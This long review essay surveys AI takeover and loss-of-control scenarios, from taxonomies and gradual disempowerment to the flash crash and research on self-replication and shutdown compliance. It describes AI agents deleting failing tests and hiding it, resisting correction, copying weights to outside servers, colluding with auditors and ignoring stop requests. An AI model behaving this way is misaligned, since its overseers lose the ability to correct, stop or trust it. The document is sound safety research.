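In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) started from seven well-known stories because they were confused about how the stories related to each other. They defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. They needed only three variables to tell the stories apart: whether AI improves suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems are misaligned.

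For the last of these, they distinguish outer from inner misalignment. Suppose developers train an AI to reduce reported crime. If it learns to stop victims from reporting crimes, the failure is outer, because the developers chose a bad target. If its goal instead becomes avoiding shutdown, and it reduces crime only because that keeps it running, the failure is inner, because its goal differs from the target.

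Comparing the stories, Clarke and Martin conclude that in the slow scenarios where the failure is outer, cruder targets bring the point of no return forward but also cause more accidents beforehand. Better measures therefore delay that point, but people may get fewer warnings before it. AIs that pursue a rich set of measures, including people's own feedback, may keep the world looking good for a long time. With somewhat poorer measures, a factory's AI might collude with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. AIs that simply maximise output would start using up water and farmland as soon as nobody could stop them.

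All seven stories involve highly capable, general AI that pursues long-term plans. Clarke and Martin consider a takeover implausible if the AI isn't an agent at all, but they don't rule out a takeover by a narrow agent and say they would welcome more stories about one. *Agentic Mess*, which von Wendt's team published two years later, comes fairly close to such a story.

In 2022, Kenton and colleagues on DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed the published arguments about misaligned AI to help researchers choose projects. They sorted the arguments by the technical cause of the misalignment and the path from there to an existential catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which an AI exploits a flaw in how its designers score it, as in the endless boat race. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fits the training examples but produces unwanted behaviour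 in other situations. The catastrophe may then come from a misaligned AI that seeks power, or from an interaction between several systems.

Their companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, puts five influential arguments in a single category, where both causes contribute and the AI then seeks power. One of them, Carlsmith's, comes very close to von Wendt's claim and leaves more room for AI short of AGI than the others might suggest. His AI must make plans and understand what power over people would let it do, but it has to outperform the best humans only on "some set of important tasks", such as engineering, persuasion or military strategy.

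*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written during an internship at the French organisation EffiSciences, says that DeepMind's two technical causes don't adequately represent some of the arguments. This criticism is fair if the goal is to understand each argument. The two causes may be enough for choosing experiments, because better scoring could prevent specification gaming but might not help with a goal the AI has already learned wrongly.

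### One great blow or many small ones?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks how existential risk relates to the everyday harms of AI, such as fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, which researchers usually treat as a separate subject. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact over the years, weakening markets, democratic institutions and trust, until another shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

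On the accumulative route, no single AI has to be powerful. Kasirzadeh focuses on AGI and superintelligence when she describes the conventional view, because most of its defenders do. But she says her argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme abilities in particular fields.

In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the danger begins when the damage passes a critical threshold. She suggests that experts might set this threshold using historical precedents and constant monitoring, but she leaves its value, the number a planner would most want, for others to work out. Without it, nobody can tell whether a country is near collapse or in temporary difficulty.

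The two hypotheses can also be true of the same catastrophe. In one of the stories Clarke and Martin compare, misaligned systems spread through the economy and behave well for years, while society's growing dependence on them makes it fragile. Then a war or cyberattack suddenly sets off a chain of automated failures, and when it ends people can no longer get rid of the systems.

### When a country's payments stop

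An invented case shows how much the choice of scheme matters. Several banks and trading firms in one country use AI agents they built separately. The payment agents may delay outgoing payments to protect their firms' cash, and the trading agents may sell assets to raise more cash.

One morning a fault at one bank holds up its payments for a few minutes. The other agents receive less than they expected, so as a precaution they pay out each minute only 80% of what came in the minute before. After ten minutes the flow of money has fallen to about 11% of its normal level (0.8^10), and after 20 minutes to about 1%. The trading agents sell, prices drop, and the payment agents hold back even more. By lunchtime shops can't take cards and employers can't pay wages.

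No agent has disobeyed an instruction, and each firm can switch off its own. But a firm that resumes payments alone will send cash to rivals whose agents are still withholding payment, so no firm wants to go first.

| Scheme | Where the payments case goes |
|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Split between mistakes and independent causes, both after deployment |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Narrow AI, interaction of agents, but only if civilisation ends |
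| Clarke and Martin | No place, because no AI takes over |
| Kenton and colleagues | Interaction of several systems, but only if an existential catastrophe follows |
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Kasirzadeh | One disruption among many, or the shock that causes the collapse |
| Whittlestone and Hobbs | Depends on whether one judges the agents singly or together |

Critch and Russell's taxonomy has the most natural place for this case, and it also explains why each agent's caution did so much harm. Paying out 80% is prudent for one bank but ruinous when every bank does it. Critch and Russell give the example of a chatbot that persuades someone to have lunch in Central Park, which is harmless until a million copies persuade a million people and cause a terrible crush. They conclude that an AI's behaviour should depend on how many others are acting at the same time.

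The classification would change if a single supplier had sold every firm the same agent, even if the events of the morning were identical. A unified group would then have created the technology, and the type would depend on what the supplier expected.

Yampolskiy comes close to describing this case when he says that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each of them is safe. But he lists this under independent causes, which he defines as an AI's modifications to itself, and the payment agents haven't modified themselves. An investigator could instead call the 80% rule a design mistake, although it would have worked well if only one bank had used it. Yampolskiy accepts that most problems fit more than one of his categories.

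Turchin and Denkenberger exclude the case only because it is too small, since they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. They don't apply this limit very strictly, because their table includes unemployment caused by AI, which their introduction rules out. Clarke and Martin's variables could describe the agents, but their scheme would still have nothing to sort. These limits make sense for studying the worst outcomes, but a central bank that used either scheme to plan for emergencies would leave out the one it is most likely to face.

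The payments failure's place in Kasirzadeh's scheme depends on the country's history. In a country with sound institutions, it might be a costly day that does no lasting harm. After years of AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks, it might be the final shock. Nobody could tell on the day which it was. Clarke and Martin regard smaller accidents with misaligned AI mainly as warnings that help people respond, whereas Kasirzadeh argues that each disruption may leave people less able to respond. The payments failure could do both if regulators install better safeguards while the public stops trusting banks.

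Whether the agents meet Whittlestone and Hobbs's three conditions depends on whether they are judged individually or as a group. Each agent does what its firm wants and accepts correction, so the only condition it clearly meets is having a lot of power. As a group, the agents arguably meet all three, because they produce a result that no firm wants and that no firm can correct alone. Gruetzemacher avoids this difficulty by including agents that drain a financial system of cash in his examples of accidental loss of control.

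### Which differences change what people do?

Some of the differences are only in the wording. Clarke and Martin's outer misalignment is roughly DeepMind's specification gaming, and their inner misalignment is roughly DeepMind's goal misgeneralisation. Critch's story of the automated production network appears both as diffusion of responsibility and as a slow takeover by many systems with a crude target.

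What people should do depends partly on when a danger arises. If the payment agents are dangerous only in combination, each could pass every test before release. A regulator would have to test them together in a simulated market, or limit how quickly they could all stop paying. The response also depends on who is accountable. A regulator could order a single supplier to recall its agents, but if there were a dozen suppliers, someone would need the authority to make every firm resume payments at the same moment. Critch and Russell want institutions that monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, which would be hard to achieve. For payments within one country, though, the central bank may already have most of the authority it needs.

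Hostile intent is harder to judge. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) observed that the other speakers at a conference disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are, but all included at least misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that people do harm with AI, while misalignment, as he used the word, means that AIs decide to do harm themselves. He suggested dropping the distinction. The payments case gives him some support, because it involves neither a malicious person nor an AI that decided to do harm, and investigators who believed in only those two types would look for a culprit who didn't exist.

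But the schemes should still account for intent. If the failure is an accident, cutting the connections between the agents will end it, because nothing is trying to restore them. If one agent had instead stopped the payments to prevent its operators from replacing it, that agent would revise its plan and look for another connection. Gruetzemacher bases his emergency measures on the same distinction.

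Critch and Russell include human intent but ask about it too late to catch some attacks. A foreign state might stop the payments by sending forged messages to agents from a dozen firms. Their first question, taken literally, is about who created the agents. No unified group did, so the classification stops there and gives the attack the same label as the accident. Yampolskiy's table handles this better because it has a category for AI that someone makes dangerous on purpose after deployment.

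The best solution is probably to record intent as one fact among others about a case, and to count the case whether or not there was intent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar approach, describing risks along several dimensions and separately tracing the steps that lead to harm. This would also suit people responding to an emergency. In the first hour they can find out which agents have stopped paying and who can restart them, but they may not learn for weeks whether a person or an AI intended it.

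## How can control be lost when no AI resists it?

In the invented payments failure, every firm could switch off its own agents but shops still couldn't take cards, so asking whether people can stop an AI doesn't help much. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether people can still get what they want. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and whose outcome isn't already settled, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever people do, and someone who wins the lottery without cheating didn't control the draw.

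By this definition, people can control a system without commanding every part of it, as a shepherd with a good dog controls a flock without directing each sheep. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court, the judges can no longer settle cases properly, even though no machine has taken their place.

### Four conditions for being in control

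Chin and colleagues set four conditions. The benefits agency that has relied on an AI for ten years could fail any of them.

The agency must be able to set goals and change them. If parliament creates a new benefit and the AI can't assess claims for it, the agency can't take on the new goal, or can do so only by replacing an expensive system that everything else depends on.

Control also requires a working loop in which managers find out what is happening to claimants, choose a response, carry it out and check the results. A break anywhere in the loop is enough to lose control. If a chatbot closes most complaints before anyone reads them, the managers may decide sensibly and act promptly, but based on a false picture of what is happening to claimants.

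The third condition is what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means having enough capacity to handle whatever the surroundings produce. A heating system, for example, must cope with a blizzard as well as an ordinary winter day. AI can reduce people's capacity or increase the demands on it. In one experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The experiment was short and covered only fractions, so it is weak evidence about experienced staff, but an agency that has lost its experienced staff altogether is in a worse position.

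Finally, the goals of a system's parts must serve the goals of the whole. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used AI to flag benefit applicants as high-risk, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Chin and colleagues presume that the system was selecting for features related to nationality and income. It could do that consistently and still work against the purpose of the benefit.

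One failure often fits several conditions. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a rubber seal had failed in the cold, which is a lack of requisite variety. But NASA was also under pressure to launch often, which conflicted with launching safely. The choice of description affects which remedy seems right, a better seal or a slower launch schedule.

### Does a missed train count?

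Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose varying degrees of control because of AI "far below the level of superintelligence", and that this has been possible for a long time. This is true on their broad definition. They count missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections as losses of control, and say that some loss is commonplace. By this standard, a timetable app causes a loss of control if it shows the wrong departure time and someone misses a train. Their conclusion does not support von Wendt's claim that an AI without general intelligence could defeat nearly all human correction, because he meant control over the AI and they mean people's control over their own affairs.

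Chin and colleagues' definition becomes more useful when one asks who has lost control, and at what level. A driver who skids and recovers has lost control of the truck for a moment but not of the delivery. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five and the ship sank. Chin and colleagues care most about whether a failure dies out or spreads upwards until people can't recover. Most of the failures in their real examples died out, so the examples show that weak AI can cause small losses of control, but not whether it can cause large and permanent ones.

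In another respect the definition may be too lenient, because people who are losing power can remain "in control" by wanting less. If the agency stops trying to decide claims correctly and aims only to pay on time, it may achieve its goal every week. Chin and colleagues could correctly reply that the agency has given up a higher-level goal, but people would notice this only if they remembered the goal, and after several decades perhaps nobody would.

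### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one way this could happen in the first part of *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works very well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter. It works much less well for helping that voter decide what would be good for the country, because nobody can quickly check the answer. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects progress on easily measured goals to outpace progress on the others.

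Suppose a hospital has 1,000 people on its waiting list and uses software to shorten it. The software could find time for 100 extra operations, which would cut the list to 900. It could also ask patients to confirm every month that they still want their operation and remove the 300 who miss the message, which would cut the list to 700. Software that tries both and keeps whichever shortens the list more will choose the second, and it will be doing what the hospital asked.

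The managers would presumably notice and start counting removed patients as failures. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people can no longer find the flaws in a measure without help, so they hand that job to machines too, and judge those machines by another measure. People may be getting richer throughout, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

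Christiano told a fuller version in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In one war game, automated drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications to make everything look fine. People add satellites and other checks. They also penalise AI systems heavily for any fraud that is discovered later, and the systems learn to avoid it. But machines come to build the sensors, the factories and the systems that check both. Eventually people can tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI.

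For much of the story people could still shut everything down, but they don't because a country that stopped alone would fall behind militarily. The machines resist only at the end, when they disable the sensors and stop or kill people who try to intervene. Christiano did not offer this as his forecast. In the story, alignment is harder and the outcome worse than he expects, but society is also more competent.

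In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI systems pursue goals, run large parts of society and reason better than the people who would otherwise correct them. The story therefore doesn't describe a catastrophe caused by narrow, passive tools, a reading that Christiano and Richard Ngo discussed. The hospital example requires none of these abilities, but the hospital's managers can still fix their measure. People permanently lose the ability to fix their measures only if machines understand most of what society does better than they do, and AI that could do that would be at least close to AGI.

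Weaker systems can still do harm for years when the people they hurt have little influence. The Dutch system ran for about six years under ordinary human management. The correction eventually came through politics, and the scandal brought down the government.

### Firms that can't afford to wait

The countries in Christiano's account keep going because their rivals do. Competition also drives Andrew Critch's 2021 story about a "production web". In the story, software companies sell assistants that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers find that the assistants can do most of their work. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without outside inputs.

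These firms sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do any harm. By the time people are sure that the firms' objectives don't include human survival, no one can stop the firms, because people depend on them too heavily and the facilities are too well defended. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

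People can begin to lose control without any manager being reckless. Suppose half of an economy keeps people in charge of decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other half automates its decisions and grows by 20%. After ten years the automated half produces about 70% of the output, and after 30 years about 93%, even if no firm changes its policy.

The advantage has to be real, however. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. The company shrank its workforce, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far and began hiring again. Automating too much had put Klarna at a competitive disadvantage. That is reassuring about present systems, but competition will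 discourage excessive automation only as long as people remain better than AI at something customers will pay for.

Governments could also impose the same limits on every firm, so that no firm would lose customers by being cautious. This should work within one country if the government wants it to. The next argument is about whether governments would keep wanting it.

### When institutions stop needing people

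*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them alive and fairly content, whatever its leaders think of them. People easily overlook this protection because they have never lived without it.

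People could lose control without any AI seizing it. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, wages stop being the main way people get money, and firms have less reason to make what people want. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Young people and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that machines may soon replace, which makes workers easier to replace.

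Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60, and then output grows to 1,000 while their share falls to 6%. They still receive 60 units and can live as before, but they direct a much smaller part of the economy, so their disempowerment is relative. If their share falls to 3%, they receive only 30 units, and it becomes absolute. Workers could be worse off than these incomes suggest, because AI companies would also be bidding for land and energy.

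*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, an earlier paper by Chin, traces a route of this kind, in which widespread AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic necessities. That route covers absolute disempowerment but would miss relative disempowerment, in which governments give everyone enough money to live comfortably but people still lose their influence.

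Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to rely on the state for protection, even if they notice the problem, because the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Firms that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies make them richer still. This doesn't require AIs to seek power together. Making each AI faithful to its owner wouldn't prevent it either, because an obedient AI lobbyist would still lobby for its owner's interests.

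Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to rebel, but in its full form it does require general intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues think the main cause would be machines that compete successfully with people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. A set of machines that could do all this would amount to AGI on most definitions. Less capable AI might cause a partial loss of control, for instance by weakening the bargaining power of workers in a few large industries.

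Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat society as something technology pushes along. He finds that the feedback loops in Kulveit and colleagues' account and in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis only make matters worse. He considers it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, given how often societies have fought over new technologies.

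Jedlička also stresses that people act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. If enough customers wrongly think a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals make it fail. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause political movements and conflict before any such AI exists. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that the slow route needs opposition to fail repeatedly, and Kulveit and colleagues show how opposition might fail but not that it would. But they do discuss opposition, so it is a little unfair to treat them as if they had forgotten it. A backlash also might not prevent the loss of control. It might stop automation in one country while others continue, or start the conflict that Jedlička thinks these accounts neglect.

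Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because their governments can get revenue from oil instead of their citizens' work. Several of them are harsh dictatorships, which fits the argument. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can become less dependent on its citizens' work without destroying representation where institutions are already strong. Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries, police and army, though, and an automated state might not.

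### What happened on 6 May 2010?

The slow routes are mostly arguments about the future, but simple programs have already produced results that nobody wanted. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each one's price based on the other's, and the price of a book about flies rose above $23 million. If one program always matches its rival's price and the other always sets its price 27% higher, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. No one bought the book, and the only harm was lost sales.

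The flash crash was the same kind of event with far more at stake. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on it in September 2010. Investors were already nervous about European debt on the day of the crash. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other investments. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

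Volume was a poor measure of how much other people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. All this trading counted as volume. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000 in this way, the 9% rule raises the fund's sales from 900 to 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared.

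The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price steadied and then began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after sharp price movements so that staff could assess the situation, and some of these firms then withdrew from the market. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

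The futures market turned during an automatic pause that was too short for anyone to discuss what to do, although Critch and Russell credit people with reversing the damage. People did cancel the worst trades and decide when to start buying again. The pause worked because it applied to everyone trading those contracts at once. When firms paused separately, each protected itself but left fewer buyers for the rest.

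The crash shows that simple programs can cause a large disturbance faster than people can understand it, but it is weak evidence that control can be lost permanently. The programs did nothing to get around the safeguard, and most of the paper losses disappeared within the hour. Bad intent may also have played a part. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to US charges that included placing orders he meant to cancel, though his share of the blame for that day is still disputed.

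The market also recovered partly because it had a recent normal state to return to. Traders knew roughly what the shares had been worth at 2:40 and could cancel plainly absurd trades. A society that had spent 30 years handing its decisions to automated firms would have no such reference point, and pausing those firms for five seconds, or even five months, might only stop food deliveries.

### Accidents by obedient systems

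An AI can also do serious harm by itself while still open to correction. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt the software environment behind a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues describe the outage in one place as a global disruption of communications and in another as regional. The second seems much more likely for a billing tool.

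In 2018 an automated Uber test car in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path. The harm was irreversible, but the car was never beyond control in von Wendt's sense, because a safety driver at the wheel could have braked at any time. Such accidents are mainly evidence about reliability and supervision, and counting them doesn't show that uncontrollable AI is getting closer.

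Human supervision can be minimal. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a phrase that rhymed with an existing slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and the offending line was reportedly added later without further approval. The AI had done what it was asked, and any of the staff could have deleted the line.

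Such accidents usually stay small because organisations use different systems and so make different mistakes at different times. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one firm fails on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is unchanged, but each day there is a 1% chance that every firm fails. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market among businesses that access language models through their providers' servers.

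People's response to a small failure can also turn it into a large one. Chin and colleagues imagine a government that uses AI to watch its border with a neighbour it distrusts. The system makes too many errors, so the government sends troops to guard the border during the repairs. The neighbour thinks the troops are preparing to attack and mobilises its own army. Engineers can switch off the faulty system at any time, but that won't make either country withdraw its forces.

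## How could an AI agent escape correction, and what has been observed?

On the active route to losing control, the AI itself obstructs the engineers who try to correct it, whereas the faulty border system doesn't resist repair. Experiments have repeatedly produced parts of this behaviour, and in July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in pursuit of a test score. No known agent has completed the route from an unintended objective to a lasting escape.

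### From a wrong objective to resistance

Developers give an agent memory and tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can work on a job for days. Flawed training or a badly set task may then lead the agent to pursue an objective that nobody intended. For example, a company might reward a maintenance agent for the percentage of software tests that pass, and the agent might start deleting the tests that fail. If an engineer then tries to change the agent's instructions, its future scores could fall. An agent that plans ahead could therefore treat the engineer as an obstacle, and it might hide the deletions, restore its old instructions or leave another copy of itself running.

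Most of these steps are ordinary. Companies give agents tools and memory to make them useful, and AI systems have exploited badly designed scores for years. People disagree mainly about the last step, in which an agent with the wrong objective starts to resist correction.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, argues that this step sets AI apart from other machines, because an AI can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. The paper cites three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents whose preferences meet some seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something they value. Under other circumstances, such agents will try to cause the button to be pressed, which is also a problem because they could do so by misbehaving.

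*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes the more familiar, informal argument that almost any agent will try to stay in operation because doing so helps with almost any goal. It argues that an agent usually has several goals, and what serves one may harm the others. Suppose the maintenance agent values finishing its job at 10 points and obeying its operators at 50. Carrying on against orders would gain it 10 points but lose it 50, so it stops, even though staying in operation would have helped it finish the job.

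The objection is logically sound, and it means that nobody can predict whether an agent will resist correction without knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each one. Developers don't know this about their models in any detail. They can only train a model to give enough weight to stopping when told, then test whether it does.

### Staying inside and getting out

An agent could escape correction without leaving its developer's computers. It would need permission to start jobs or change code, and would have to keep its overseers from noticing its activity. The developer would supply everything else, including the hardware, the electricity and the model's own weights. But the agent would depend on people continuing to run the machines, and a developer that found out could shut down the whole cluster.

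An agent that copies itself elsewhere loses this free supply, but no single company can then turn off all the copies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomous replication into getting the weights to an outside server and adapting to the new surroundings. The copy needs machines with suitable chips, software to run the model, and money or stolen access to keep the machines going.

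As with an infectious disease, whether copies spread depends on how many times each copy tries to replicate before someone removes it and how often an attempt succeeds. With 20 attempts and a 2% success rate, each copy leaves 0.4 successors on average, so 100 copies become 40, then 16, and soon die out. If each copy survives long enough to make 100 attempts, it leaves two successors on average and the population doubles every generation. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without catching every copy, by finding copies sooner or securing more machines.

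Escaping correction inside the developer's own systems looks easier than doing so outside them, because it takes fewer skills and the developer has already granted much of the access the agent needs. It is also harder for outsiders to see.

### Can models copy themselves?

In 2025 Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which separately measures the skills a model needs to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it running. The team tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest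 versions counted. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy there, and whether that copy could then do the same to another server. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. A fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread across four machines on three continents from one prompt, without human help.

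The paper concludes that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical". That is true of the technical act, but the models were following a prompt, so the results show that they can replicate, not that they are inclined to. The 81% figure also applies to servers with known kinds of weakness. An escaped agent would have to find such servers, with suitable chips, while their owners tried to remove it. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, but a model whose developer keeps its weights secret would have to obtain them first.

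### Nineteen studies and a cautious verdict

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence for active loss of control, rather than how alarming the results are. They count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They drew up a list of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, from published accounts of how this might happen. They then found 19 studies relevant to these properties, in searches that ended in August 2025. Because some studies concern several properties, they made 25 assessments in all.

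Three of the authors independently scored every assessment for three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures the thing it claims to measure. A model that recognises a well-known test may have memorised it, without knowing anything about its own situation.
- **Content validity** is whether the test covers the whole of that thing. Winning short written debates is only a small part of persuasion.
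- **External validity** is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". The team rated a study's evidence as speculative if any score was "insufficient". Otherwise, they rated it as weak if most scores were "proceed with caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". They then combined the studies of each property and worked out how stricter or more generous scoring would have changed the results.

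| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
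| Reward hacking | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". Their verdicts describe which way the evidence points and how strong it is, so a weak verdict does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. If two short-sighted witnesses report a crack in a bridge, the evidence is weak, but nobody should conclude that the bridge is probably sound. They also decline to combine the eight verdicts into one estimate, because nobody knows how the properties interact or whether having all of them would be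 enough.

The review rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it considered disagree. Pan and colleagues found signs of the ability, while RepliBench found that models fell short, and under the team's rules the two results cancel out. The newer replication experiments came too late for the review. Each label rests on little evidence, and a second positive study of similar quality might raise this one to "weakly plausible".

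Situational awareness means that a model knows what it is and what circumstances it is in, and acts on that knowledge. The three studies in favour could not rule out that models were repeating things they had memorised. The strongest study in the review was designed to rule this out, and the models it tested failed. But two of the favourable studies were good enough to keep the verdict at "weakly implausible". This is the only verdict that switches between plausible and implausible depending on how strictly the studies are scored.

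None of the 25 assessments received a "reasonable" score for external validity. That may never change for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would release a model onto the internet to see whether it can survive there. The evidence could therefore stay weak even if the danger grew. The selection of studies, by contrast, probably makes the danger look greater, since the team favoured influential papers and striking results attract more attention than null ones.

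### 63,000 requests to stop

Many of the best-known experiments put models into a crisis. In one study in the review, Lynch and colleagues presented 16 models with emergencies, such as imminent shutdown or replacement, and found self-preserving behaviour. Uuk and colleagues point out that a harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's goal. The models may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. Christopher Summerfield and others have compared such research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into the animals' signs. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives more weight to the experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, because all three found agents trying to avoid shutdown, but it agrees that they don't show a desire to survive.

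In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to requests to stop during ordinary work rather than crises. (The colleagues include Thornley, who proved the theorems.) They took 50 recordings of agents at work from each of three collections: two standard programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and a set of real sessions between developers and an AI. They inserted each of six requests to stop at ten points in every recording. The requests included a plain order, a notice that someone had cancelled the task, and a warning that the budget was nearly spent. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

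Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the real sessions. That is about 1,200 of the 63,000. The average hides large differences between models, and the results changed a good deal when the researchers removed the signature check:

| Model | Ignored the request, with signature check | Ignored it, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
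| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These figures are for Terminal-Bench. The last column comes from a separate trial in which the researchers hid a stop request inside a file or database that the agent had to read. An agent should ignore such a request, because otherwise anyone who can edit a file could halt it. Gemini nearly always obeyed genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones.

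This supports the sceptical reading of shutdown tests, that an agent may ignore a request only because it doubts where the request came from. On Terminal-Bench, disobedient agents most often gave suspicion as their reason. The runs without the signature check also lacked any mention of a trusted operator and any reminder that the agent could check, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the signature check.

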